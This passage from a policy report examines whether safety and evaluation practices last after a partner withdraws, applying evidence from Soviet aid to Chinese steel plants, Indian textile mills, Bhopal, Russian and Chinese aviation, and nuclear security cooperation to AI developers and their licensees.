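A developer could try to avoid these problems by sharing how it tests its models while keeping the scores and the details of the models private. If OpenAI gave SB OAI Japan its test for hacking ability on those terms, SoftBank's staff would not learn which OpenAI models had done badly or how OpenAI had built them. That would remove much of the worry about revealing weaknesses.

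Withholding details about a partner's own model would do little to prevent the transfer of capability. Anyone with the safety test could train a model to pass it, and the prompting techniques would work on other models. In the Long March case, the reviewers were examining Chinese data about a Chinese rocket and hardly needed to reveal anything about an American one, but the US government worried most about the method.

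The receiver would also find it harder to learn from methods without results. Singapore's institute found the bug in its 2024 maths test only because it could compare results with the American and British teams. If those teams had shared their methods but not their results, the institute would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Partners can avoid this problem by practising on a model that both already have. The institutes used Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they could compare every answer without exposing a private model. A developer and its licensee could do the same with an older open-weight model before the licensee tested anything confidential. This works well for tests involving maths or fraud, but less well for those involving biological weapons, where the questions and techniques are themselves dangerous.

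For those subjects, partners might run the test inside a secure computer system that hides the questions from the model's owner and the model's weights from the tester. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such a system can protect the test data. The result could be enough for a cloud company that only needs to know whether a model passed, but a joint venture that expects to test its own models one day would still have to learn how to write the questions.

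## What do long-run studies show about which transferred practices last?

A partner may also stop helping altogether. In July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts from the factories it was helping China to build, and stopped sending machinery. Some of the steel plants already had Soviet machines and training, some had only the machines, and others had neither. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows all three groups for four decades. It is unusually good evidence on what lasts, because it covers what the plants kept after the foreign partner had gone.

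### What the Soviet Union sent

The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a programme to copy whole Soviet factories in China. Despite the name, there were 139 projects, together worth about 46% of China's GDP in 1949. The twenty steel projects contained 304 plants. Each plant had its own planning, finance and labour departments, so Giorcelli and Li could treat it as a separate firm.

The Soviet Union planned to send every plant both machinery and training. The machinery was among the best in the world, and some of it was so new that few Soviet factories had it. Soviet experts, who planned to stay for about three years, taught engineers science and planning, supervisors how to manage workers and control quality, and technicians how to run the new machines.

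Some of the lessons were simple routines, such as requiring each shift to inspect its machines and hand them over to the next in good condition. At the furnaces, the experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time to analyse molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so staff could catch a bad batch while they were still making it.

### How delays created a comparison

Most of the help arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The experts had to learn to use the new machines before teaching others, and their translators took longer than planned to learn Chinese. In the meantime, all 304 plants started production with old Chinese equipment. By the time the Soviet Union pulled out, 98 plants had the machines and the training, 91 had only the machines, and 115 had neither.

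Three of the plants, in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were each meant to get a copy of the same Volgograd blast furnace. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet team trained the staff at Baotou but had to go home before it reached Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who studied both countries' steel industries for decades, visited in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

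### Forty years of results

Giorcelli and Li used annual reports on each plant from 1949 to 2000 to compare how plants' output changed after the year each received, or should have received, Soviet help. They also measured productivity, meaning how much steel a plant made beyond what would be expected from its workers, equipment and materials.

| | Machinery only, compared with neither | Machinery and training, compared with machinery only |
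|---|---|---|
| Output after 2 years | No clear difference | 7.9% higher |
| Output after 20 years | No clear difference | 19.1% higher |
| Largest difference in output | 12.0% higher, in year 7 | 48.7% higher, in year 40 |
| Largest difference in productivity | 7.0% higher, in year 6 | 46.4% higher, in year 40 |

The machines alone gave a plant a modest advantage that disappeared within about twenty years, while training gave it an advantage that kept growing long after the teachers had left.

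The growth came partly from methods that the Soviet experts never taught. By the late 1960s the Soviet machinery was obsolete, and the trained plants replaced it. Twenty years after the transfer, these plants were 78 percentage points more likely than the machinery-only plants to use continuous casting, a newer way of shaping molten steel. The Soviet training had also covered how to set up research laboratories to look for better methods. The trained plants had gained a set of routines and also absorptive capacity, the ability to find and apply new knowledge, which they could use on problems their teachers had not foreseen.

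At least one routine also lasted. The experts had taught engineers to service machines before they broke. After one year, the trained plants did no more of this planned maintenance than the machinery-only plants. After five years, the planned share of maintenance was about 15 percentage points higher at the trained plants, and after twenty years it was about 30 points higher. The trained plants had adopted the routine in practice, and it continued for decades after the partnership ended. But maintenance also kept the furnaces running, and the government judged managers mainly on output. A routine is more likely to last if it helps managers reach their targets than if it gets in the way.

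The trained plants also took unusual care to train successors to their experts. They opened schools for technicians and ran courses for their own engineers. This training mattered most during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when most advanced education in China stopped. The Communist Party rotated engineers and managers less at the 304 plants than elsewhere, and Giorcelli and Li found no mention of managers or skilled workers being dismissed in that decade in the records they saw.

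### Could something else explain the gap?

Giorcelli and Li argue that the three groups of plants were similar before the transfer, which makes it less likely that the Soviet Union sent its experts to plants that would have done well without them. The groups were due to receive equipment of similar value at similar times. In the year before the transfer, they had almost the same output, productivity and number of engineers, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. It would also have been hard to redirect help to the best plants, because each plant copied a particular Soviet one and the translators had learned the vocabulary of a single project.

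Giorcelli and Li also checked whether the Chinese government later favoured the trained plants, and found no systematic differences between the groups in raw materials, production quotas, loans or the experience of local politicians. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of 1958, does not seem to have hit one group harder than another. Leaving out Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks before the war, barely changed the results.

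Chinese statistics from this period are known to be unreliable. Giorcelli and Li argue that theirs are better than most, because the government collected them for its own use and other firms in the industry checked them. Customers could also check how much steel arrived. And after the Sino-Soviet split, officials had more reason to play down the Soviet contribution than to exaggerate it. These arguments are convincing for steel output but less so for maintenance, since the trained plants had learned statistical methods and may just have kept fuller records. However, separate government archives confirm that the trained plants adopted more new technology.

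The result also seems to hold outside steel. Among firms from all the projects, those that received training had 41.5% higher value added in 1985 than those that received only machinery. The difference was 52.0% between 1998 and 2013.

The study has two remaining limits. No plant received training without machinery, so the study can't show what training achieves alone. It therefore has no equivalent of an AI developer that trains a partner's staff but doesn't share its model. Also, for much of the period China had a command economy in which factories rarely closed. All 304 plants were still operating in 2000. In a competitive market, some would have failed and their routines would have been lost.

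### Did the practices spread?

China built another 684 plants around the 304, to supply them or use their steel, and none of these was eligible for Soviet help. Plants linked to one that had received only Soviet machinery produced 10.0% more than plants linked to one that had received neither machinery nor training, but they were no more productive. A link to a trained plant added a further 20.3% to output and 19.2% to productivity, probably because the trained plants also ran courses for engineers from related plants.

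The benefits also reached local education. In the late 1990s, universities in counties with a plant that had received training were 10.4 percentage points more likely to offer science and engineering degrees than those in counties with a plant that had received only machinery.

For most of this period the state owned both the trained plant and its supplier, so neither lost anything by sharing. Practices seem to spread less easily between independent companies. Even General Motors, which owned part of NUMMI, was slow to learn from it.

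### The Indian textile mills

The steel study mostly measured output, which only indirectly shows what staff were doing. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) counted the practices themselves. In 2008 they began a randomised experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which had 28 plants in total. Consultants promoted 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as labelling yarn, servicing machines regularly and rewarding staff for performance.

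The consultants spent a month examining each experimental plant. They then spent four months helping the treated plants to change, while the control plants received only recommendations. Some plants in both groups of firms got no consulting, so Bloom and colleagues could see whether practices spread within a firm.

At their peak, the treated plants used 60% of the 38 practices, according to the American Economic Association's *Keeping up best practices* (2020). Nine years after the experiment, they used about 46%. They had dropped about half of the practices they adopted during the experiment, but the total fell less because it also includes practices they had before the consultants came or took up later. An AI company could similarly keep the same number of safety tests while dropping most of the ones its partner taught it.

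The experiment still had a lasting effect. When Bloom and colleagues returned after nine years, the treated plants remained about 20 percentage points ahead of the control plants. Without the control group, they would have seen mainly the decline.

Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. When the researchers asked why plants had dropped practices, two of the most common answers were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. A new plant manager has never worked with the consultants and may not know why the previous one insisted on a daily check, so the check can easily stop if the directors are too busy to ask about it.

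These explanations are plausible but less certain than the effect of the consulting. The researchers chose at random which firms got intensive help, but managers' departures were not random, so a plant might have lost both its managers and its good habits because it was badly run.

### Pizza, buildings and ships

Some other businesses lose knowledge much faster, and some lose hardly any. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) uses a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania that sold the same brand but had ten different owners. The cost per pizza fell as a store made more of them, but the store soon lost much of what it had learned.

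Studies like this usually treat knowledge as a stock that grows with each pizza a store makes and loses a fixed share each week. If recent experience predicts a store's costs much better than older experience does, researchers infer that the older knowledge has faded. Darr, Argote and Epple suggested that high staff turnover might be responsible, but their data did not confirm it. They also found that stores learned from other stores with the same owner but not from stores with different owners, even though all had the same franchisor. A licensor with many licensees has a similar problem, because what one licensee learns from an incident may never reach the others.

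The pizza result doesn't apply everywhere. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from a firm of architects and engineers and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". This may be because professionals stay longer than pizza cooks and keep better records, but that is only a guess because the study covered one firm.

Measurement can also exaggerate forgetting. Earlier research had reported that American shipyards quickly forgot how to build Liberty ships, the cargo ships of the Second World War. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) used National Archives records to account for changes in what the yards were building, and found that the rate of forgetting was much lower than reported and may have been zero. A yard that switches to a harder ship gets slower even if it has forgotten nothing. Similarly, an AI safety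 team might find fewer faults because faults in newer models are harder to detect.

### How fast might a practice disappear?

If a firm loses half of its new practices in nine years, as in the Indian figures, and the rate of loss is constant, it loses roughly 7.4% of its remaining new practices each year (1 − 0.5^(1/9)). A firm that adopted 20 practices would lose one or two in the first year and have ten left after nine years.

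The constant rate is an assumption, and the plants may instead have dropped most of the practices soon after the consultants left, or several at once when a manager resigned. Training for ordinary workers may fade faster. In a footnote, Bloom and colleagues give a half-life of two to three years for training workers in quality, which implies a yearly loss of 21% to 29%.

Faster staff turnover could greatly speed up the loss of practices. Suppose each practice depends on one employee and has a 50% chance of ending when that employee leaves. If 15% of these employees leave each year, the firm loses 7.5% of its practices annually, close to the Indian rate.

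| Staff who leave each year | Practices lost each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 79% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% | 61% | 23% |
| 45% | 22.5% | 47% | 10% |

Handovers would help practices last. If departing staff spent a month with their successors, and this cut the chance of a departure ending a practice from 50% to 25%, a firm that lost 30% of its staff each year would keep as many practices as a firm without handovers that lost 15%.

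Nobody seems to have measured such a rate for AI safety practices. The table shows how much could depend on turnover, but it isn't a forecast for SB OAI Japan or any other venture.

### What helped practices to last

Practices seem to last longer when the people who learned them stay and teach others. The steel plants had unusually stable staff and their own schools, while the Indian mills lost practices when managers left. Neither study tested the effect of turnover separately, but both fit this pattern despite covering very different economies. An AI company that sends engineers to learn from its partner should therefore decide early whom those engineers will teach.

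Managers also have to keep asking about the practice for it to last. The evidence for this comes mainly from the Indian firms' own accounts, but it is easy to see how the same thing could happen at an AI developer. An executive who once read every red-team report before a launch might get busy raising money and stop. The red team might carry on for a while, then start sending a one-page summary. A year later, the company might give two of its members other work without anyone objecting.

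The evidence that visible benefits help practices last is more indirect, because neither long-run study compared practices that benefited their users with practices that did not. In the steel plants, the practices that lasted raised output or reduced waste. From the early 1960s, customers could also refuse faulty steel, so a plant that neglected quality control would soon have its steel rejected. But a visible benefit is not enough by itself. The Soviet machines were obviously useful, yet their advantage faded in plants without trained staff.

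### Why a safety practice may fade faster

A company that drops a safety practice seldom has an accident that prompts it to resume, because accidents are rare with or without the practice. By contrast, when a steel plant stops servicing its furnaces, one breaks down and the manager has a reason to start again.

Safety practices also lose out when attention is scarce. Suppose a company loses 7.4% of all its practices each year through ordinary turnover, and its managers also cut 10% of the remaining safety practices each year because they can't see what these achieve. After nine years, it would have 50% of its other practices but only 19% of its safety practices. The 10% is invented, but even a small extra annual loss adds up.

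AI safety work can also become useless while people are still doing it. A hacking test written for this year's models may be too easy for the models of 2028. Staff who learned only how to run the test could keep running it, and the practice would look from their records as if it had lasted. The steel plants that received training avoided this problem with their machinery because their engineers could develop new methods. An AI partner would need staff who can recognise when a test no longer measures anything and write a new one.

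Some safety practices may last much longer than this suggests. A regulator or a large customer can supply the missing consequence by asking for test results before each release, as the steel plants' customers did by returning bad steel. Partners could also choose practices that are useful in everyday work. A log of everything an AI agent does can help investigators after an accident, but it also helps programmers find ordinary bugs, so somebody will complain if it stops working.

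## What happened to safety in hazardous industries when foreign partners left?

At a chemical plant or an airline, neglecting a safety practice can kill hundreds or thousands of people. Four cases from hazardous industries show what happened after a foreign partner withdrew or handed control to local managers.

| | What the partner supplied | What changed | Who checked afterwards | What happened to safety |
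|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal pesticide factory | Basic design, training, a safety survey | The last American employee left in 1982 | Mainly the factory's own managers | A disaster in December 1984 |
| Russian airlines | Aircraft, parts, manuals, advice | Sanctions ended all of it in March 2022 | Russia's own inspectorate | More reported incidents, but no clear trend in accidents |
| Chinese nuclear sites | Training, instruments, demonstrations | Contact with US weapons laboratories ended in 1999, and civilian work later faded | Chinese agencies | Much better at civilian sites, unknown at military ones |
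| Chinese airlines | Aircraft, training, model regulations | China's regulator took charge, but the partners stayed | The regulator and international auditors | Over eleven years without a fatal airliner crash |

Only the Russian airlines lost their foreign partners completely and all at once, so these cases are better for comparing who checked safety than for measuring how a partner's departure affected it.

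### Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of Union Carbide India Limited, which made pesticides in Bhopal. According to Peterson's *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (2008), Indian policy required foreign firms to share ownership with Indians and train them in every part of the work. The government also had to approve which jobs foreigners held and how long they stayed. Replacing foreign staff with Indians was therefore planned from the start.

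The most dangerous part of the Bhopal factory made and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. Union Carbide supplied the basic design, and Indian engineers worked out the details. The unit's first Indian managers and supervisors trained at Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia in 1981 and 1982. A US judge later noted that only one American worked at the factory between 1980 and 1984, and he left in 1982.

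In May of that year, Union Carbide sent American experts to survey the factory's safety. They warned of a possible toxic release from the MIC unit and criticised the upkeep of safety valves and the high turnover of operators. They also found workers cleaning filters without first fitting a *slip blind*, a metal plate that keeps fluid out of the rest of the pipework. The Indian company replied with an action plan and later sent progress reports. Union Carbide says that the factory fixed the problems well before the disaster and that none of them caused it. But the progress reports came from the managers whose factory had done badly, so they are weak evidence that workers had changed how they cleaned the pipes.

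The factory lost money after 1981, and by late 1984 it was running at a fifth of its capacity while its owners prepared to sell it. Staff who had trained in West Virginia left for better jobs, and less skilled people replaced them. Union Carbide had recommended 3 supervisors and 12 workers for each shift in the MIC unit. Managers cut this to 1 supervisor and 6 workers. The first operators had needed a science degree or an engineering diploma, but eventually operators needed only eight weeks of training.

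Managers also neglected the safety equipment. They had switched off the refrigeration that kept the MIC cool and drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the factory. The flare meant to burn off escaping gas had been out of use for weeks because of a corroded pipe.

On the evening of 2 December 1984, a supervisor ordered workers to wash some pipes. In the generally accepted account, they did so without a slip blind, the same omission the Americans had noticed two years earlier. One worker saw that the water was not draining properly, stopped and reported it. His superior, who worked in operations rather than maintenance, told him to carry on. Water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of MIC. By 11 p.m. the pressure in the tank had risen from 2 to 25 pounds per square inch, but it often varied that much, so nobody was alarmed. By 12.30 a.m. it had reached 55, and soon afterwards gas began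 to pour out of the vent.

About 40 tons of gas escaped in two hours. The Indian government estimated that about 2,000 people died immediately, while local activists estimated up to 10,000. By 1990 the state government had listed 3,818 people as killed by the gas, and another 200,000 to 300,000 had been injured.

Union Carbide blames sabotage. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy it hired, concluded in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose to the tank to spoil the chemical. The consultants argued that the washing water could not have reached the tank, because investigators later drilled into a pipe it would have passed through and found the pipe dry. They also cited inconsistent entries in the factory's logs and a missing pressure gauge, which would have left an opening for a hose.

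The theory is possible, but Union Carbide has never proved it in court, and the company was facing huge claims for damages when it paid for the study. Indian prosecutors charged managers rather than a saboteur, and in 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted several of them of causing death by negligence. Even if a saboteur let the water in, that would not explain why the refrigeration was switched off, why the crew had been halved, or why the scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas with caustic soda, failed to work.

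Some of the factory's weaknesses came from inadequate equipment rather than poor maintenance. The flare was too small for a major leak even when working, and the water sprays could not reach the top of the vent. Keeping more American staff in Bhopal would have done little to fix these weaknesses unless somebody had paid for better equipment.

On 11 September 1984, Union Carbide's managers received a safety survey of the West Virginia plant, which warned that a water leak could start a runaway reaction in an MIC storage tank. *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis published by campaigners for the victims, points out that such a reaction occurred in Bhopal less than three months later. Union Carbide is not known to have passed on the warning before the disaster. An American engineer in Bhopal might have heard about it from colleagues.

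But a foreign partner's presence does not guarantee safety. Union Carbide ran the West Virginia plant itself, and that plant had a string of smaller leaks in 1985. In Bhopal, the company still had a majority stake and could have sent another survey team, but it relied on local managers to look after an unprofitable factory that it wanted to sell.

### Russian airlines since March 2022

Western-built aircraft carried most Russian airline passengers when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, Western governments banned the supply of aircraft and parts, and Boeing and Airbus stopped providing technical advice and manual updates. Russian mechanics kept their skills and their old manuals, but manufacturers revise manuals as they learn from faults worldwide, so an old copy slowly becomes less reliable.

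Irish leasing companies owned 515 of the aircraft, which were registered in Bermuda and Ireland, according to *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. An aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered, and Bermuda began suspending these certificates in early March. On 3 March, Aeroflot flew one aircraft from Cairo to Moscow, a day after it lost its certificate.

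The Russian government then let airlines register leased aircraft in Russia without proof that the aircraft had been removed from the foreign register. The transport minister told the upper house of parliament that Russia had transferred almost 800 aircraft to its register and would not return them, because otherwise the country "would remain without aviation". The US Commerce Department began listing aircraft that had apparently gone to Russia in breach of export controls (Flight Safety Foundation, 2023). A foreign mechanic who serviced a listed aircraft risked breaking American law.

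ICAO asked Russia to prove that the aircraft were no longer on their old registers. When Russia did not, ICAO declared a "significant safety concern" on 15 June 2022. It objected that airlines were flying aircraft without valid certificates or any assurance that a responsible authority was overseeing them. ICAO had not inspected the aircraft or found them badly maintained.

In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), the Russian Federation argued that the decision was political and that ICAO had not audited Russia on site since 2014–2015, when the country scored 80.69% for safety oversight. It also claimed an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures from 2020 to 2024, compared with 2.0 in ICAO's member states overall. The complaint about the audit is fair, but the accident figure is less helpful because it combines years before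 and after the sanctions.

Accidents are also too rare to reveal a moderate decline in safety quickly. Suppose a country has a million departures a year and its accident rate rises by half, from 1.6 to 2.4 per million departures. If accidents happen independently, the country still has a 31% chance of having no more than one accident in a given year.

Incidents, such as engine faults and emergency landings, are more common, so they should show a change sooner. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) compiled a count from public sources because it could not find an official register. 112.ua's *The number of incidents involving Russian aircraft reached a record in 2024* and The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) reported Novaya Gazeta Europe's later counts.

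| Period | Incidents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2023 | Over 120 | An average of 55 in the same months of 2018–2022 |
| January–November 2024 | 208 | 161 in 2023 |
| January–late November 2025 | Over 800 | Just over 200 in the same period of 2024 |

The last row probably exaggerates the change. The 2025 count includes flights that airlines cancelled because of a fault, while the 2024 count of 208 left out faults that staff found before the flight. JACDEC, a German company that tracks air safety, recorded just over 60 incidents by October 2025 and an average of 66 a year since 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as It Seems* (2026). Its data show a clear jump after 2022 but nothing like a fourfold rise in 2025, and some of the jump reflects more open reporting.

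An increase after 2022 is still likely. Russian airlines carried fewer passengers in 2023 than in 2019, so extra flying cannot explain why incidents doubled. But along with sanctions, the war brought drone attacks and interference with satellite navigation, which also endanger flights. In July 2025 an old Antonov airliner crashed in the Russian Far East, killing all 48 people on board. The plane was a Soviet design, so a shortage of Boeing parts can't have caused the crash directly. One expert told The Moscow Times that without sanctions an aircraft that old would probably have been retired, but investigators were also considering pilot error.

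The most convincing evidence of a decline comes from Russia's own aviation inspectorate, which has little reason to exaggerate it. In February 2026 its head said it had grounded more than 480 aircraft, about half the fleet, over breaches between 2023 and 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Ural Airlines to Extend Airbus A320 Lifespan Amid Parts Shortages* (2026) adds that inspectors had found repairs by unauthorised firms and falsified maintenance records, which means the airlines with false records only appeared to follow Western maintenance rules.

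Other airlines seem to be following the rules even though they lose revenue by doing so. The newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at eleven airlines were not flying, as reported in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). The groundings are a sign of trouble, because the airlines lack spare parts. They may also reflect caution, since an airline that cared only about revenue might have flown some of those aircraft anyway.

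### Nuclear security in China and Russia

To protect its nuclear material, a country needs guards and fences, but it also has to measure the material precisely, or an employee could steal a few grams at a time unnoticed. The US began teaching Chinese scientists to make these measurements in 1984. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997.

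By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker credits them with founding China's system for accounting for nuclear material, which China first used at two nuclear power plants. But when Hecker visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, in March 1994, he found its safety and security practices lax or non-existent.

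American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a joint programme the following year. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration at the Beijing institute in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine guards, sensors and record-keeping in one system. Hecker had wanted to include basic science to build trust, but American officials kept the work mostly to security and arms control.

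In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and China cut off contact with the laboratories. An American government panel agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage but recommended reviewing the scientific contacts rather than abandoning them. Attempts to restart the programme a few years later failed over the wording of a letter. A Chinese general wanted the US to state that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial, but American officials would only state that it had been legal.

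Civilian cooperation resumed, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a training centre for nuclear security, which opened in 2016 in Fangshan, on the outskirts of Beijing. The centre lets China train its own staff without American teachers, much as the steel plants' schools did after the Soviet experts left.

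Unofficial work continued too. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that held workshops with Chinese experts from 2014 until the pandemic halted it in 2020. Participants planned responses to imaginary terrorist attacks, and the organisers deliberately included younger specialists. Hecker writes that by 2026 military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters hardly existed.

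Hecker saw some of the results himself on about 40 visits to China over thirty years, and he reports that the lax practices of 1994 changed dramatically. He is less consistent about the military sites. He writes that the Americans do not know how much those sites adopted, because they lost direct contact in 1999. Elsewhere he says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute could pass on what it had learned. That improvement is plausible, but he did not observe it at the military sites, and he spent years promoting the programme. The training centre is good evidence that China invested in nuclear security, but outsiders can't tell whether a guard at a weapons site would report a missing container.

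China's weapons scientists also began working with Russian laboratories in the early 1990s, and were still doing so when Hecker wrote. He found plenty of Russian material on their joint science but very little on nuclear security. Secrecy may explain some of the gap. Even so, a new partner can replace the lost technical help without sharing the old partner's interest in safety.

Russian scientists were the Americans' equals in nuclear technology, but after the Soviet collapse the Russian state could barely pay its guards. American money therefore mattered at least as much as American knowledge, and it paid for fences, detectors and better records. Russia ended most of this work in late 2014, and Americans have since had no regular way to check whether Russia maintains the equipment. No major theft has been publicly reported, but the Russian government could have hidden one or failed to notice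 it.

### Chinese civil aviation

In 1992, crashes at Nanjing and near Guilin killed about 250 people. Chinese airlines were buying modern jets faster than they could train people to fly and maintain them. Boeing hoped to sell China many more aircraft, and a crash would damage its name as well as the airline's, so it trained Chinese pilots, mechanics and officials, often for free. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised China's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which based many of its rules on American ones. American airlines also had to review the safety of Chinese carriers before selling seats on the Chinese carriers' flights.

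The CAAC turned this advice into enforceable rules. It required airlines to record and analyse data from ordinary flights, so managers could catch a pilot's habit of landing too fast before it caused an accident. It also restricted the industry's growth. In 2007, for example, it stopped accepting applications for new airlines for about three years because it thought the industry was expanding too quickly.

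After a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, Chinese airlines had no fatal airliner crash until March 2022, even though they carried far more passengers than in the 1990s. ICAO audited the CAAC's oversight in 2007 and rated it well above the world average. Airlines also had regular audits under a scheme run by their international trade association. Outside auditors can miss problems, but they don't lose money when an aircraft is grounded.

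The CAAC has also shown that it can disagree with the Americans who taught it. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, it was the first regulator to ground the model, two days before the FAA. It did not approve the repaired aircraft until December 2021, about a year after the FAA did. The delay was costly because Chinese airlines had nearly 100 of these aircraft standing idle. The trade dispute with the US may have prolonged the ban, but the original grounding looks like a safety decision.

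The CAAC is less open about accidents. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed and killed 132 people. American officials told reporters that the flight data suggested a deliberate dive. Three years later the CAAC had not published a final report, so other airlines could learn little from its investigation.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Boeing and the FAA, because newer aircraft are safer and flying became safer in most of the world over the same period. The foreign partners also stayed, so nobody knows how Chinese airlines would manage without them. But the local regulator did make costly safety decisions of its own, and Bhopal had no regulator that did so.

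### How much can four cases prove?

The cases suggest that a safety practice is more likely to last if someone local can stop dangerous work and has a reason to do so. The CAAC had the power to ground aircraft, and the Chinese government did not want another series of crashes. In Bhopal, the people who could have stopped production were also trying to cut the factory's losses. The Russian inspectorate is harder to classify because it suspended half the fleet over three years but answers to a government that needs the aircraft to fly.

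This is a reasonable hypothesis, but four cases can't establish it. Bhopal and Chinese aviation are well known because one was a disaster and the other a success, and choosing such extreme cases may exaggerate the importance of local checking. Other foreign companies in India also handed their plants over to local staff, mostly without a catastrophe. If one plant in 200 had a disaster after its foreign staff left, we could learn from Bhopal how that could happen, but nothing about the other 199.

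The partners also left for different reasons. Union Carbide was following Indian policy and then lost interest in a failing business, while the airlines' suppliers left because of a war. A war or a collapse in sales can make an industry less safe even if every foreign expert stays. A better test would compare many similar plants that lost their partners at different times. Delays in Soviet aid made this kind of comparison possible for steel, but nobody seems to have done it for accidents, perhaps because serious ones are rare.

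### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than these industries. An airliner can fly for 25 years, and most of its 2022 manual is still correct in 2026. AI safety tests go out of date far sooner, so a company that lost its AI partner might need new tests within months.

It would also be harder to tell with AI than with aviation whether safety had got worse. Aviation has an agreed definition of an accident and counts departures, so anyone can calculate an accident rate, though the Russian figures can still be disputed. AI developers have no common definition of a serious incident and no agreed equivalent of a departure. If a licensee reported twice as many incidents after its partner left, its system might be less safe, it might have twice as many users, or it might be reporting more honestly.

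AI also has little like an airworthiness certificate. When Bermuda suspended its certificates, every aviation authority in the world could see that something was wrong. In most countries, an AI company needs no licence to keep a model running, and no inspector visits each year to check whether it still follows its safety rules. If OpenAI left SB OAI Japan, the Japanese government's AI safety institute could offer advice but could not order a model taken out of service.

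AI may be safer in one respect. The MIC stayed in Bhopal after the Americans left, but a developer that runs its own model can remove the danger from that model by switching off a former partner's access. A partner that holds the weights is more like a Russian airline, because it can keep using the model indefinitely without the developer's fixes or warnings.
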